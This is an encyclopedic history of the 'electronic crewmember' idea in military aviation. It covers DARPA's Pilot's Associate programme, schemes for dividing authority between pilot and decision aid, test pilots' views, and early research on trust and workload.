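# The electronic crewmember: a human operator and an AI decision aid as one crew

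## What an electronic crewmember is, and the first programme to build one

An electronic crewmember is an intelligent decision aid designed to work as a member of the crew, sharing its goals and tasks. A decision aid is software that assesses a situation or recommends an action to the person who has to decide. The idea of an electronic crewmember developed in military aviation in the 1980s, when engineers in the United States, Britain and West Germany began to ask whether artificial intelligence could do some of the work of a fighter's second crew member. The first large programme to try it was the Pilot's Associate, run by the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's office for high-risk research. It produced working simulations but never reached an operational cockpit. The wider field is now called human-autonomy teaming, and it covers the design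 of teams of people and capable machines in control rooms as well as aircraft.

An electronic crewmember interprets the situation and proposes actions alongside a person who is doing the same. Aircraft had carried other kinds of automation for decades before this. An autopilot holds the height, heading or route that the pilot has set, but it cannot judge whether the route is still a good one. An alarm reports a single condition, such as low oil pressure, and leaves the crew to work out what that means for the flight. An uncrewed aircraft has nobody on board to advise. *The Crew Assistant Military Aircraft (CAMA)*, a paper on a later German system, explains that conventional automation covers nearly all of a pilot's practised handling skills, some of the rule-following, and very little of the reasoning. CAMA was meant to assess the crew's current goals, interpret the flight situation in light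 of them, and detect what the pilot intended.

René Amalberti and Gilles Champigneux, who worked on a French counterpart, offered a practical test for whether a computer should advise the pilot or control the aircraft directly. It appeared in Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992), the proceedings of a 1990 workshop. They wrote that when a computer can always pick the best solution, aviation practice is to connect it directly to the aircraft and leave the pilot out. Tactical advice did not meet that standard, and they doubted that it soon would. An imperfect aid therefore has to propose solutions, and the pilot needs to see some of its reasoning to judge them.

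### An uncertain radar contact

Suppose a pilot is flying a single-seat fighter low over enemy territory at night. The radar picks up an aircraft that sends no identification signal. The decision aid compares the aircraft's speed, height and radar emissions with stored descriptions of known types, and labels it on the display as hostile, "70% sure". The pilot can turn away, carry on, get ready to fire, or spend a few seconds looking for better evidence.

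The number is useful only if the aid has *calibrated confidence*, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of every hundred contacts it labels hostile with 70% confidence, about seventy should be hostile. If only forty are, a pilot who trusts the figure will shoot at many friendly contacts.

*Trust* is the operator's estimate of how likely the aid is to be right. *Reliance* is how often the operator acts on its advice or leaves a task to it. Reliance can change while trust stays the same, because it also depends on the stakes and the time available. A pilot who thinks the aid is right seven times in ten may still refuse to fire on its label alone, because an error could kill a colleague. The same pilot, with a fuel leak and two minutes to the target, may act on every label because there is no time to do anything else. *Automation bias* occurs when the pilot stops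 checking and so follows a wrong label or misses an aircraft that the aid failed to report.

How much checking a pilot can do depends on *workload*, the share of a person's mental capacity that the current tasks take up. Flying at 200 feet in the dark leaves little spare capacity, which reduces the pilot's *situation awareness*, or knowledge of what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Here, that means knowing that there is a contact, that it may be hostile, and that it will soon be close enough to shoot.

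*Authority* is the right to take a decision or carry out an action. *Responsibility* is the duty to see that a task is done well, and to answer for it if it is not. An aid might have authority without responsibility, as when it may release decoy flares by itself but the pilot still answers for the result. *Function allocation* is the division of tasks between person and machine. It is dynamic if it can change during the work, as when the aid takes over the fuel checks because the pilot is busy with the contact. A *level of autonomy* is a named setting that fixes what the machine may do without human approval.

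The aid's advice draws on *intent inference* and *knowledge engineering*. Intent inference is working out what a person is trying to do from their actions and the situation. For example, if the pilot banks hard away from the contact, the aid may conclude that the pilot wants to escape, and show routes home instead of firing data. Knowledge engineering is obtaining expert knowledge and putting it into a form that a machine can use. Before the software could label anything, somebody had to ask experienced aircrew how they tell a bomber from an airliner.

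### More data and fewer people

The electronic crewmember was an answer to the complaint that cockpits gave pilots too much information at once. Brigadier General Ronald Yates, who managed the F-16 fighter programme, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Toward the Totally Integrated Airplane* that pilots were now getting tremendous amounts of compressed information from many sources at the same time, and that a pilot often "doesn't know what to do first."

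John Retelle, DARPA's manager for the Pilot's Associate, made the same case to air traffic specialists in October 1985, in a talk that appears in the Transportation Research Board's *Artificial Intelligence and the Air Traffic Control System* (1986). Military pilots plan missions at length on the ground, but the plan may change in flight. If a radar aircraft calls a pilot flying at 200 feet at night to say that the valley ahead is unusable and to take another, the pilot can't work out a new route on a pad strapped to the knee. Retelle also worried that pilots who had never seen combat might freeze or fumble in the first days of a war, and he hoped that expertise stored in software would help them through.

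The other pressure was to reduce crew numbers. W. G. Semple of British Aerospace described it in *Machine Intelligence for Aerospace Electronic Systems* (1991), the proceedings of a Lisbon symposium held by AGARD, NATO's aerospace research advisory group. The need to save money had already made single-seat aircraft normal for air-to-air fighting and was extending their use to ground attack, even deep strike. Meanwhile, sensors, weapons and countermeasures were growing more complicated. Some of the resulting work, such as calculating when a missile can reach its target, suits a machine. But Semple thought the computer would also have to take on tasks that people had always done, such as deciding where to point the sensors, because there were no longer enough people to do them.

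Yates, Retelle and Semple all had aircraft or programmes to promote, and none of them offered measurements, but an account from the customer's side supports theirs. In his keynote to the Defence Research Agency's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1995), Group Captain G. A. Miller of the British Ministry of Defence recalled the original navigation and attack system of the Jaguar strike aircraft. Its makers had integrated it into the cockpit so poorly that people thought it had contributed to several fatal accidents, and it took almost ten years for a better one to replace it. Miller concluded that future aircraft systems would have to share the intellectual work as well as be properly integrated.

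### The name and the workshops

The editors of the Wright Laboratory proceedings trace the name "electronic crewmember" to *Star Wars*, in which the pilot Luke Skywalker flies with the robot R2-D2 plugged in behind the cockpit. Engineers speculated about how to create such a pair. A real robot would weigh too much, so they turned to putting its intelligence into the aircraft, and cockpit designers and programmers began using the terms "electronic crewmember" and "black box back seater". Retelle was warier of the comparison, and told the 1985 audience that these were "expert systems", programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. DARPA was modelling the rules on crew members such as a copilot, a flight engineer or an electronic warfare officer. Retelle called the result a surrogate crew of sorts, meant to assist the pilot rather than act in the pilot's place.

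In April 1987, US Air Force speakers gave a paper on workload and situation awareness in future aircraft, first to the Royal Aeronautical Society in London and then to the Ergonomics Society in Swansea. Part of it dealt with sharing work between the pilot and an electronic crewmember. Both audiences asked whether the pilot is always in charge, whether the two can really be called a team, and why a pilot is needed at all.

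American, British and German specialists had already discussed holding a workshop, and the questions convinced them that they needed one. It took place at Ingolstadt in Bavaria in September 1988 under the title *The Human-Electronic Crew: Can They Work Together?* A second followed in the same town in September 1990, with the subtitle *Is the Team Maturing?* The third, subtitled *Can We Trust the Team?*, was not held until September 1994, in Cambridge, because the end of the Cold War had led governments on both sides of the Atlantic to reorganise their defence establishments. Each workshop brought pilots together with cockpit designers and AI specialists. According to the 1990 volume, a modest example had persuaded a sceptical British Tornado pilot by the end of that workshop. It was an aid that could guide a crew home after an attack when fuel was low.

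There was little dispute that the pilot should be in charge. The Pilot's Associate engineers made this their first design principle, and the aircrew at Cambridge said they would accept an electronic crewmember if it did not surprise them and they remained in command. In the Defence Research Agency keynote, Miller justified keeping the pilot in charge by arguing that nobody could build an electronic equivalent of human intelligence because there was no agreed model of it, and that computers could not match people's ingenuity in dealing with the unexpected. His argument rested on the limits of machines in 1994, so it does not rule out a better machine taking the lead.

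Calling the pair a team was harder. Carl Lizza and Douglas Rouse of the US Air Force, writing with two colleagues from industry in the Wright Laboratory volume, took the human backseater as their model. Two people who fly together start from the flight manual and, over many flights, develop an unwritten contract about who does what and when. A good partner also senses when to stop talking. Pilots told Lizza and his colleagues of ordering weak backseaters to go "cold mike", meaning to keep working but stay quiet. One discussion group at the 1990 workshop was less convinced, because human crews communicate a lot through gestures and glances, which a computer can neither give nor read. Someone also objected that the military chain of command has no rank of associate, but others disputed this.

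Lizza and Rouse asked why there should be a pilot at all, since their simulated missions had needed so little from one. A finished system would probably be able to continue the mission if the pilot passed out. They thought this might eliminate pilots in some roles but not in general, because people and computers are good at different things and because the sensors and the software that merged their data were too weak for an aircraft to operate on its own. They considered mixed formations of piloted and semi-autonomous aircraft more likely.

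### The Pilot's Associate

The programme arose as much from DARPA's need to fund computing research as from the needs of pilots. In the early 1980s the agency wanted to spend much more on computing. According to Good Science Project's history *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, believed that Congress would pay only for recognisable military products. Robert Kahn, who headed the computing office, thought it foolish to promise particular products from research whose course nobody could predict. Cooper won, and the Strategic Computing Program went ahead with three showpiece projects: a driverless reconnaissance vehicle, a planning aid for naval commanders and a helper for fighter pilots. The abstract of *The Pilot's Associate* (1987) accordingly gives the project two purposes, to improve pilots' situation awareness and to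 test and guide new work on speech, parallel computing and knowledge-based software.

The workshop editors date the programme to 1985, but the Air Force engineers who ran it date it to February 1986, when construction began. Two teams worked in parallel. Lockheed led eight companies and university groups on an air-to-air version with $13.2 million from DARPA. McDonnell Aircraft led a team of three on an air-to-ground version with $8.8 million. Both firms agreed to bear half the development cost because they expected the experience to help them bid for the Air Force's next fighter.

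Retelle's plan of 1985 had four expert systems. By 1990 Lizza and Rouse were describing six parts:

- situation assessment, which works out what is around the aircraft and how dangerous it is
- system status, which tracks the health of the aircraft itself
- mission planning, which makes and remakes the route
- tactics planning, which chooses the response to an immediate threat
- the pilot-vehicle interface, which decides what to display and follows what the pilot is doing
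- an executive, which coordinates the other five

*Pilot's Associate* (Banks and Lizza, 1991) lists two assessors, two planners and a pilot interface, the same design without the executive. DARPA had split up the work partly because the pieces matched what pilots do, and partly because no single computer of a realistic size looked able to run it all. The split created a coordination problem, which Retelle had foreseen. He asked the 1985 audience "What is the most compelling disaster?" when an engine is on fire, unknown radars are sweeping the aircraft, a controller wants it somewhere else, two missiles have locked on, and each expert system has something urgent for the pilot.

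In the AGARD volume, Lizza, Sheila Banks and Michael Whelan describe how the parts of McDonnell's version handle one event. In a simulated mission of early 1989, a lone aircraft with the performance of an F-15 flies at 200 feet and 450 knots to attack a column of tanks. Soon after it crosses the front line, the search radar of an unknown missile site comes on somewhere ahead.

Situation assessment infers from the sensor data whether the radar is searching or already tracking, how long until the aircraft comes within the site's reach, and when the earliest shot could come. It then ranks the site among the other threats, compares the site's reach with the planned route, and flags the legs that now fall within that reach. The executive registers a problem, sets the goal of dealing with it, and monitors whether that goal is met. Tactics planning chooses between a long-term response (go round)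 and a short-term one (get out now), based mainly on distance. This site is far enough away for the aircraft to go round it.

Mission planning then redraws the route using a "danger map", which gives each point a value based on how lethal the known missile sites are there and whether they would have a line of sight to an aircraft at 200 feet. It searches the map with A*, a standard method that repeatedly extends the partial route with the lowest combined score for the path so far and the estimated remainder. A coarse search picks the waypoints, a finer one fills in the path between them, and a last step allocates fuel and speed so that the aircraft still arrives on time. System status supplies the fuel state. The interface shows the pilot the terrain overlaid with missile ranges and lines of sight, marks the most dangerous site, and signals when that site could fire.

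Later in the mission, just after the aircraft has released its weapons, another site appears so close that the aircraft is already inside its lethal range. Now tactics planning picks the short-term response, and mission planning reworks only the legs that matter for getting clear. (In this version the two planners shared one module, and system status did nothing except watch the fuel. The parts were less equal than the diagrams suggest.)

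### Dividing the work before take-off

The version the Air Force engineers called Demonstration 3 added the Mission Support Tool, a program for use on the ground. Before a mission, the pilot used it to set which tasks the aid would perform at each stage and which the pilot would keep, along with preferences for tactics and displays. In the example of the uncertain radar contact, a pilot could in principle let the aid label contacts and rearrange the screens without asking on the way in, but keep control of every route change near the target.

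Lizza and Rouse emphasised this tool in the Wright Laboratory volume. Trust, they argued, depends on expectation and predictability, and a pilot who has set the defaults and tried out different schemes on the ground has a baseline for what the aid will do in the air. They saw this as writing down part of the contract that human crews work out by flying together. The tool also helped meet another of their principles, that controlling the aid must take the pilot less effort than the aid saves, because the pilot didn't have to spend effort in flight on decisions already made on the ground.

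The designers also wanted dynamic function allocation, in which the aid would take on tasks as the pilot's workload rose, within limits approved beforehand. Lizza and Rouse admitted that, because the division of tasks would then shift, the pilot would not necessarily know who was responsible for what at a given moment. They left it to later real-time tests to find out whether this confusion was tolerable. They also had not settled whose preferences the aid would reflect. They wanted individual pilots to tailor it but expected squadrons to do so, and acknowledged that the decision depended more on schedule and cost than on any design philosophy.

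### What the demonstrations showed

Lockheed showed its system in a cockpit simulation in March 1988. The system found and dealt with a stuck fuel valve, made a new mission plan when circumstances changed, advised the pilot on evading an attack and released flares. According to Good Science Project, thirty minutes of flight took 180 minutes to compute. A further demonstration in November 1989 included reasoning from less perfect sensor data, and Lizza and Rouse still put the speed of Demonstration 3 at about six times slower than real time. At that rate, advice that should take ten seconds takes a minute, during which an aircraft at 450 knots covers seven and a half nautical miles. Advice does not have to be as quick as flight control, though. The 1990 workshop distinguished the thirty updates a second that avionics need from the second or two that suits a person.

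The figure of six is Lockheed's. McDonnell's first integrated version, in June 1988, ran about 120 times slower than real time, so one minute of flight took two hours, and the software could support only one of the six planned mission segments. Lizza, Banks and Whelan attribute these problems to the team's decision to design for a massively parallel computer that did not exist. The team had relied on studies showing that rule-based systems spend 70 to 90 per cent of their operations matching patterns, work that many processors could share. To imitate such a computer, they linked six ordinary AI workstations and a small general-purpose computer, and each machine had to send every change in its memory to all the others before the simulation could advance a step. They had also divided the knowledge into very small rules to suit the parallel computer, which greatly increased the amount of matching.

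In five months the builders rewrote most of the system, with larger rules, more conventional code and subsystems that no longer waited for one another. The new version ran in real time in February 1989, although the goal had only been to run ten times slower than that. The builders called it a functional skeleton and thought they could credibly claim only that the improvement over 1988 was impressive. The danger map took several minutes to compute, so it had been prepared before the simulation started. For Demonstration 3, which McDonnell scheduled for October 1990, the system updated the map during the flight, but it still lacked the parts meant to estimate the pilot's awareness and catch the pilot's errors.

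After the 1988 demonstrations, DARPA told both teams to stop assuming unlimited computing power and to aim for processors that a real aircraft might carry. Phase Two began in early 1990, the year the whole programme was due to finish under Retelle's original schedule. It was to end with Demonstration 4, in which a pilot would fly a full mission in a real-time simulation. The software would be rewritten in C++, a faster language, and several combat scenarios would be used to measure how much the aid helped.

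Nobody had made that measurement yet. Lizza and Rouse wrote in 1990 that experimental validation would have to wait for Demonstration 4, and that until then the case for the aid rested on preliminary studies and subjective evaluations. The programme's papers of 1990 and 1991 give only the aims of that final demonstration, and Good Science Project's history describes the demonstrations of 1988 and 1989 but no later ones. The public record of the Pilot's Associate therefore shows that cooperating expert systems could produce sensible plans in a simulator, but it contains no comparison of pilots flying with and without the aid.

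### Why no fighter carried it

After the 1988 success, the Air Force hoped to have a system in aircraft within three years. Two years later, Lizza and Rouse expected a flight test in five to seven years. According to Good Science Project, it was fairly clear by about 1991 that the system would not reach a cockpit.

Speed was one obstacle, but computers were improving about as quickly as the planners had assumed. The more serious problem was that the software, however fast it ran, could not reliably recognise certain manoeuvres by other aircraft or predict the positions that would result from them, which is most of what a pilot wants to know about a hostile contact. The separate expert systems also pursued separate objectives and sometimes gave the pilot contradictory advice. Lockheed's engineers made real progress on the contradictory advice with a "plan and goal graph", which helped the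 system infer what the pilot was trying to achieve so that its parts could advise towards the same end.

Banks and Lizza, the Air Force's chief engineer and manager on the project, listed the remaining gaps in 1991: methods for reasoning under uncertainty, models of the pilot, development tools, and ways to verify and validate this type of software. The last may have been the most serious for an aircraft. In the Transportation Research Board volume from the 1985 workshop, Robert Brown of NASA had warned that expert systems do not fail gently but begin to give absurd answers near the limits of their knowledge. A combat aid reaches those limits whenever an enemy does something new. Brown said that engineers knew little about how to test for such failures.

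Whether the programme failed depends on which of its two purposes it is judged by. Banks and Lizza pointed out that it had aimed to drive the technology forward and had needed technology that did not exist. By that standard, a list of gaps in the technology was a legitimate result. The Air Force got nothing it could put in a fighter, but the US Army used some of the results in a helicopter programme, the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate.

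## How authority was first divided, 1987 to 1990

Cockpit designers used to divide tasks between the pilot and the machine early, then leave that division alone. Terry Emerson and John Reising of the US Air Force opened the Wright Laboratory volume by arguing that this would not work for an electronic crewmember. They described cockpit design as five steps: a mission analysis, a preliminary design, and trials in a mock-up, a simulator and the air. Designers allocated functions near the start, and the allocation could stay fixed because the computer only processed data when a person directed it to. But when a machine can begin actions itself, how much it ought to do depends on how busy the pilot is and what is attacking the aircraft, and the designer cannot know either in advance.

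### Spoken and implied consent

Emerson and Reising wanted work to move between the pilot and the aid during the mission. They had already raised this idea, *dynamic function allocation*, in their 1987 paper on workload. In their 1990 version, every transfer requires the pilot's consent, which may be active or implied.

The pilot can give active consent in a few words. After a failure, the aid reports the fault, the pilot says "Fix it", and the aid handles the details. If the mission changes, the pilot names a new target, such as a railway bridge, and the aid handles the navigation, threat avoidance, fuel and choice of weapons. The pilot hands over a lot of work this way but knows which tasks the aid has taken over and when.

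With implied consent, the designer writes into the aid's knowledge base how much work it may take on in each phase of the mission. The pilot agrees to those limits by accepting the mission and its rules, without having to say so, and the aid can then act within them unprompted. In Emerson and Reising's example, several missiles are attacking an aircraft. The pilot sees one and starts to dodge it, which takes up most or all of a person's attention. Without waiting for permission, the aid uses flares, chaff (strips that confuse radar) and electronic jamming against the others.

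The example is persuasive because hardly any pilot would object to the flares. But Emerson and Reising also wrote that such a transfer could happen without the pilot being conscious of it, which is harder to accept in other cases. Suppose the aid classifies the pilot as too busy to manage the fuel and pumps some between tanks, which shifts the aircraft's balance mid-turn. Whether the pilot consented to that depends on how carefully someone wrote the rules and whether the pilot remembers them.

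The Pilot's Associate team's principles, also in the Wright Laboratory volume, allowed a pilot to approve or reject a plan explicitly, decide before the mission, or show approval or rejection by what he or she did next. The pilot could also ignore the plan, and the results of doing so had to be predictable.

### Ten ways to share a task

Engineers already had a scale for describing how far a machine should act alone, which came from work on remotely controlled submersibles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how a person on the surface might supervise a partly autonomous vehicle searching for objects or handling them underwater. Their scale runs from the human doing everything to a computer that acts independently and decides whether to tell the human. Undersea work is in one way more forgiving than air combat, because an operator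 who can't tell what a mechanical arm is doing can usually stop it and think, while a pilot has to keep flying.

At the first Ingolstadt workshop, in 1988, Krobusek, Boys and Palko proposed a scheme for aircraft that defined ten "operational relationships" between a pilot and a system, each describing who may do what in a single task. Mark Hicks and Ian Ross of British Aerospace then used the scheme in interviews with eight of the company's test pilots and reported the interviews in the Wright Laboratory volume. The right-hand column of the table shows where those pilots placed some tasks.

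| Relationship | What the system may do | Where the test pilots put tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A | Nothing: the pilot performs the activity | Releasing weapons |
| B | Perform a fairly simple activity automatically | Correcting its own faults during start-up |
| C | Remind the pilot, if the pilot has asked for or authorised this | No example |
| D | Remind the pilot without authorisation | No example |
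| E | Prompt the pilot with unrequested information | Calling "break port" when a missile approaches; for most, calculating attack and escape paths |
| F | Perform the function, with the pilot's consent | Moving fuel when this affects performance; for some, flying the aircraft through an engagement |
| G | Act only under set conditions | Hydraulics, for some pilots |
| G1 | Act, and tell the pilot at the same time | Defensive aids, for most pilots |
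| G2 | Act, and tell the pilot at the first convenient moment | A variant: gathering information and holding it until the pilot can attend |
| G3 | Act autonomously | Reconfiguring the aircraft after damage; managing the sensors, if accurate |

The lettered levels only roughly follow increasing autonomy. At B, the second level, the system already does a whole job, although a simple one. C, D and E cover what the system may tell the pilot, which Hicks and Ross considered separate from what it may do. They suggested removing those three and merging the rest into five levels: the system always does the task, sometimes does it, does it and tells the pilot, asks first, or leaves it to the pilot. The biggest change for the pilot comes between F and G. Up to F, the system takes no significant action until the pilot agrees. From G onwards, it acts unless the pilot steps in, so it goes ahead even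 if the pilot is distracted.

Krobusek and colleagues defined a small number of levels of autonomy, each of which assigns an operational relationship to every function on the aircraft. A level for the flight to the target might put fuel at G1, route changes at F and weapons at A, and a level for the attack might move route changes to E. The pilot would choose a level when planning the mission and could reset it in flight, so a single selection would change the division of many tasks at once. This saves effort, but the pilot has to remember what each level contains.

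### What eight test pilots would hand over

The eight pilots had 31,400 hours of fast-jet flying between them, with 3,000 to 5,000 each, in aircraft including the Tornado, Harrier, Jaguar, Phantom and F-16. Hicks and Ross used questionnaires and structured interviews to ask them about aircraft systems, situation assessment, tactics and the cockpit interface.

The pilots were happy to give up routine work. They particularly wanted the system to start the engines and do the pre-flight checks, because an emergency take-off puts them under a lot of pressure. They wanted it to alert them only to a significant failure and to explain how that failure would reduce the aircraft's performance. It should not decide whether to fly, since a pilot might choose to go anyway. After battle damage, the system could rearrange the aircraft's controls and equipment by itself. The pilots did not want to hear the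 technical diagnosis, but they wanted to know at once if the aircraft could no longer roll as fast to the right.

They were also prepared to hand over the sensors, a much larger concession. All of them wanted a system that combined the sensor data into one tactical picture, but they doubted that anyone could make it accurate enough. They thought they would let it run at G3 if it proved accurate in repeated trials and gave a confidence level with each label (for example, "I'm 70% sure this is a Flanker", a Soviet fighter).

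The pilots unanimously insisted that the pilot release the weapons, whatever else the system did in an engagement, and that the defensive system never throw the aircraft into an evasive turn without warning. They objected to unannounced turns because the system might be wrong, an enemy might trick it, and an unexpected violent turn can injure the pilot. Hicks and Ross thought these reasons alone could not explain such strong opposition, and concluded that the idea "went against the grain".

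The test pilots' answers roughly matched Emerson and Reising's missile example, in which the pilot dodges the missile and the aid releases the flares. The difference is that most of the test pilots wanted the system to tell them what it was doing as it did it. They feared that an enemy could trick it into detecting threats that did not exist, though they recognised that watching for such tricks might add to their workload.

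The pilots disagreed about tactics. Most wanted the system only to give advice, but a few would let it fly the engagement with their permission. One said this would give a single aircraft almost the capability of two, because the pilot could watch for threats and check systems as a second crew member would.

The pilots were much less receptive to changing the division of work in flight. Hicks and Ross reported a consensus that levels of autonomy would not and should not be adjustable in flight. The pilots expected such changes to come when they were busiest and to cause confusion. They would accept, at most, a division fixed before take-off, which is close to what the Mission Support Tool offered. Even changing the settings between missions seemed unlikely to them, because they would have to memorise another arrangement. They also said they might not use a system that made their job significantly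 more complex, even if it gave them an advantage in combat.

This is useful evidence about what experienced pilots would resist, but weak evidence about what would work. Hicks and Ross acknowledged that the sample was small and unrepresentative, and that its members were probably more cautious than pilots then joining squadrons. They also accepted that the opinions might be wrong and would probably change. None of the pilots was speaking from experience with such an aid, and they had some difficulty imagining how levels of autonomy would work in practice. Hicks and Ross used the ten relationships to prompt the pilots during the interviews and then to sort their answers, which partly explains why the tasks fit the letters so neatly.

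### Five modes and the rules for changing them

Robert Yadrick of McDonnell Douglas, Carol Lynn Judge of the US Air Force and Victor Riley of Honeywell proposed a simpler scheme in the Wright Laboratory volume. They took the pilots' dislike of dynamic allocation seriously. In their view, the real issue was whether an aid could take on tasks without explicit authorisation and still be predictable. They suggested giving it a few modes with clear limits, for example:

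- **Inactive:** the aid monitors, assesses and plans, but takes no action and does not start communication with the pilot.
- **Standby:** it can also speak up when a condition set by the pilot occurs, such as crossing a waypoint or meeting a threat.
- **Advisor:** it gives assessments, plans and instructions, but does not act.
- **Assistant:** it advises, and also performs the tasks that the pilot has explicitly given it.
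- **Associate:** it does all this and takes over further tasks as needed, according to events, the current plan, safety, the demands on the pilot and the pilot's preferences.

The pilot could select any mode at any time. If the aid lacked information, had too little confidence or developed a fault, it might explain why and drop to the highest mode it could still manage. It would return any control tasks in an order based on their priority and the pilot's preferences. The display would always show the current mode, and the pilot could call up a list of what the aid had authority to do. Yadrick and colleagues also wanted a "panic button" that would make the aid return the aircraft to a safe situation while the pilot worked out what was happening.

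These rules improve on ten relationships applied to dozens of functions, since a pilot can remember five words. But they make the aid predictable mainly in the first four modes, where it does only what the pilot has set or asked for. In Associate mode, the one that advocates of dynamic allocation wanted, the division still shifts with the aid's own judgement. The aid also steps down when it lacks information or confidence, which is most likely when something unexpected happens, so it may hand tasks back just as the pilot gets busy. And a disoriented pilot may not realise when to press the panic button, a problem that automatic ground-collision avoidance later addressed for one kind of accident. Yadrick and colleagues asked what should happen when a pilot fails to recognise the need for help, but did not answer the question. They had not tested the modes, and said that researchers still had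 to work out how many there should be and when the aid should change between them.

### The case for changing the division in flight, and the case against

The strongest reason for dynamic allocation is that the right division of tasks changes with the situation. In the Wright Laboratory volume, Stephen Selcon and Robert Taylor of the RAF Institute of Aviation Medicine pointed out that an aid that needs permission for every small chore is least useful when the pilot is busiest. When little is happening, it may be better for the aid to do less, so that the pilot stays involved. Yadrick and colleagues added that people may be better than computers at a task in some circumstances and worse at it in others, because people make decisions differently under stress. A fixed list of who does what can't allow for this, and human crews don't work from one. When a workshop participant asked whether crews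 reallocate tasks as they fly, another replied that they do and that the job requires it. There was also some experimental support, as John Deaton of the US Naval Air Development Center cited earlier research by William Rouse and others in which aiding that adapted to the situation had improved performance.

The case for a predictable division is that the pilot has to know which tasks the aid is handling. A pilot who isn't sure whether the aid is handling the flares may release them twice or not at all, and the extra attention needed to find out can cancel the work saved. Human crews can have the same trouble. In one discussion group, someone suggested that air forces had adopted single-seat cockpits largely because two people could confuse or usurp each other's responsibilities, though Semple had given money as the reason. When a task comes back to the pilot, performance can also suffer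 because the pilot has not been doing it. Deaton called this loss an "automation deficit" and expected it to be worse for cognitive tasks than for tasks of perception and movement. The test pilots objected on similar grounds, because they wanted to understand how all their aircraft's systems would perform throughout the mission.

Deaton's programme was designed to weigh these effects against each other. Its first experiment used a two-seat simulator without motion. Subjects kept their own aircraft on a moving target while classifying symbols as friendly or hostile as they came within range. The researchers varied the number of symbol types and how often symbols appeared, solely to find suitable levels of workload. In the planned follow-up, subjects would do three tasks at once, continue while one became harder, with or without automation, and then return to the original tasks. Comparing the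 last stage with the first would show the automation deficit. Deaton predicted that cognitive tasks would show both the larger benefit and the larger deficit. If so, the tasks most worth handing to an aid are also the hardest to take back, and repeatedly passing them between operator and aid could lose much of the benefit. The 1990 paper gives the design and the predictions but no results.

Some of the disagreement comes from using one name for two kinds of change. Yadrick and colleagues noted that the F-15 already reallocated small tasks. When its radar locked on to a target during a long-range search, the display rearranged itself. If a missile on the right wing had locked on and the target then crossed to the left, the aircraft passed the lock to a missile on that side. Pilots liked this because it was what they would have done by hand. This kind of reallocation is dynamic but predictable,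 because the same visible event always has the same effect. Yadrick and colleagues were working on a more ambitious system, in which a running estimate of the demands on the pilot would trigger the change. A pilot cannot see that estimate and so cannot easily anticipate the change. On the evidence available in 1990, reallocation tied to visible events had a good record on a small scale, while reallocation tied to an estimate of the pilot's workload did not yet have one in a combat aircraft. The test pilots would also have ruled out deliberate changes of level by the pilot, but they had never flown the arrangement they were judging.

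### The crew as a small group

Selcon and Taylor approached the division of authority through research on human groups, asking what makes a good team and whether the answer could help an engineer judge an electronic crewmember. Their model, in the Wright Laboratory volume, has four parts with five features each, which together make a 20-item audit. An assessor would mark each feature of a proposed system as primary, minor or absent.

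- **Goals** are what the team is trying to achieve. The audit looks for clear objectives, a shared understanding of them, awareness when they change, importance to the mission and a high chance of success.
- **Resources** are the members' abilities and tools. The team should have enough expertise, have it ready for use, have a variety of it, be able to combine it and be able to add more.
- **Structure** is the lasting pattern of roles, communication and power. It should follow from the objectives, give access to the resources and encourage members to keep to the team's norms. The other two items are dynamic function allocation and levels of autonomy.
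- **Processes** are how members communicate and interact. The audit looks for several channels of communication, information flowing both ways, turn-taking in leadership, a shared understanding of the situation and trust.

Two feedback loops connect the parts. If the team performs badly against its goals, it may need different resources, such as new expertise. As its members learn, the structure may change too, with tasks moving between them or a new leader emerging.

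The model's way of dividing tasks is reasonable. If only one member can do a task, that member gets it. In Selcon and Taylor's example of judgement under uncertainty, the computer combines the probabilities, because people do this badly, and the person uses the result to decide. If both can do the task, the choice should depend on what they called "meta-goals". These are conditions, such as good situation awareness, that are not part of the mission but without which it is likely to fail. A pilot might therefore keep a task that the computer does equally well, because doing it helps the pilot follow events.

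A system scores higher on the audit if it has dynamic function allocation, which is taken as a sign of a mature team, although the main dispute was whether the crew should have it. A system with a fixed division of functions, which the test pilots preferred, would therefore score lower. Multiple channels of communication also raise the score, although Selcon and Taylor's own review of the research found that adding channels beyond speech does not help with some kinds of problem-solving. They presented the audit as a prototype and did not report using it on a real system. They also warned that a crew of one person and one machine might behave in ways that human teams do not, and that the model assumes a high degree of trust.

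### Who leads when the aid chooses what to show

In human groups, the member through whom most information passes gains influence over the others and tends to look and act like the leader. The Pilot's Associate was designed to combine the sensor data and manage the displays, which would put it in this position. Selcon and Taylor's most contentious claim is that such a computer must perform at least part of the leader's role, and that the pilot agrees to this by implied consent.

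A French study provides some evidence that a guidance system with no authority over pilots can still determine where the less experienced ones fly. René Amalberti and Gilles Champigneux, in the Wright Laboratory volume, reported on fast, low-level missions in which every pilot had to leave the planned route near the target because of a radar threat. The aircraft's guidance kept showing the direct heading to the target, which took no account of tactics. The novices followed that heading, while the experts ignored it for 10 to 30 seconds as they returned to the approach they had planned. The study also shows that pilots with a plan of their own could resist the system's influence.

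An officer on a warship can lead others and influence the captain without holding the captain's authority. George Brander of the British Ministry of Defence described the Principal Warfare Officer, who runs an operations room of up to thirty people and directs the defence of the ship. The captain remains in overall command but depends on this officer for much of the information, so the officer has to know what the captain intends and will want to be told.

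Selcon and Taylor are therefore right if leadership means influence over what the other member thinks and does, but not if it means authority, because a pilot who relies on the aid's picture can still refuse to act on it. That right to refuse is less useful when the pilot cannot tell what the aid has left out. The test pilots insisted on releasing the weapons themselves but would have let a sufficiently accurate system run the sensors alone. If that system labels a friendly aircraft as hostile, the pilot still decides whether to fire, but the label may determine that decision. The pilots recognized this danger and described their "nightmare" as an aircraft that gave them a clear but wrong tactical picture because an enemy had deceived it.

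Selcon and Taylor were willing to give the computer authority too in situations such as when hard manoeuvring makes the pilot black out, though they acknowledged that this had moral and political implications. One of the workshop's discussion groups agreed that, given what future aircraft would have to do, nobody could expect the pilot always to be in control. It added that nobody had yet dealt successfully with this question, which was a matter for policy as much as research.

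## Trust and judgement under uncertainty, 1989 to 1994

A pilot's right to refuse an aid's advice is useful only if the pilot knows when to refuse. Victor Riley, one of the designers of the five modes, tried to model that judgement with equations. His paper in the Wright Laboratory volume treats trust, self-confidence, workload and risk as quantities that change during a flight, and relates them to how often the pilot relies on the aid and how often the pilot and the aid are right. The volume's editors considered this progress because people at the 1988 workshop had discussed trust without offering a way to study it.

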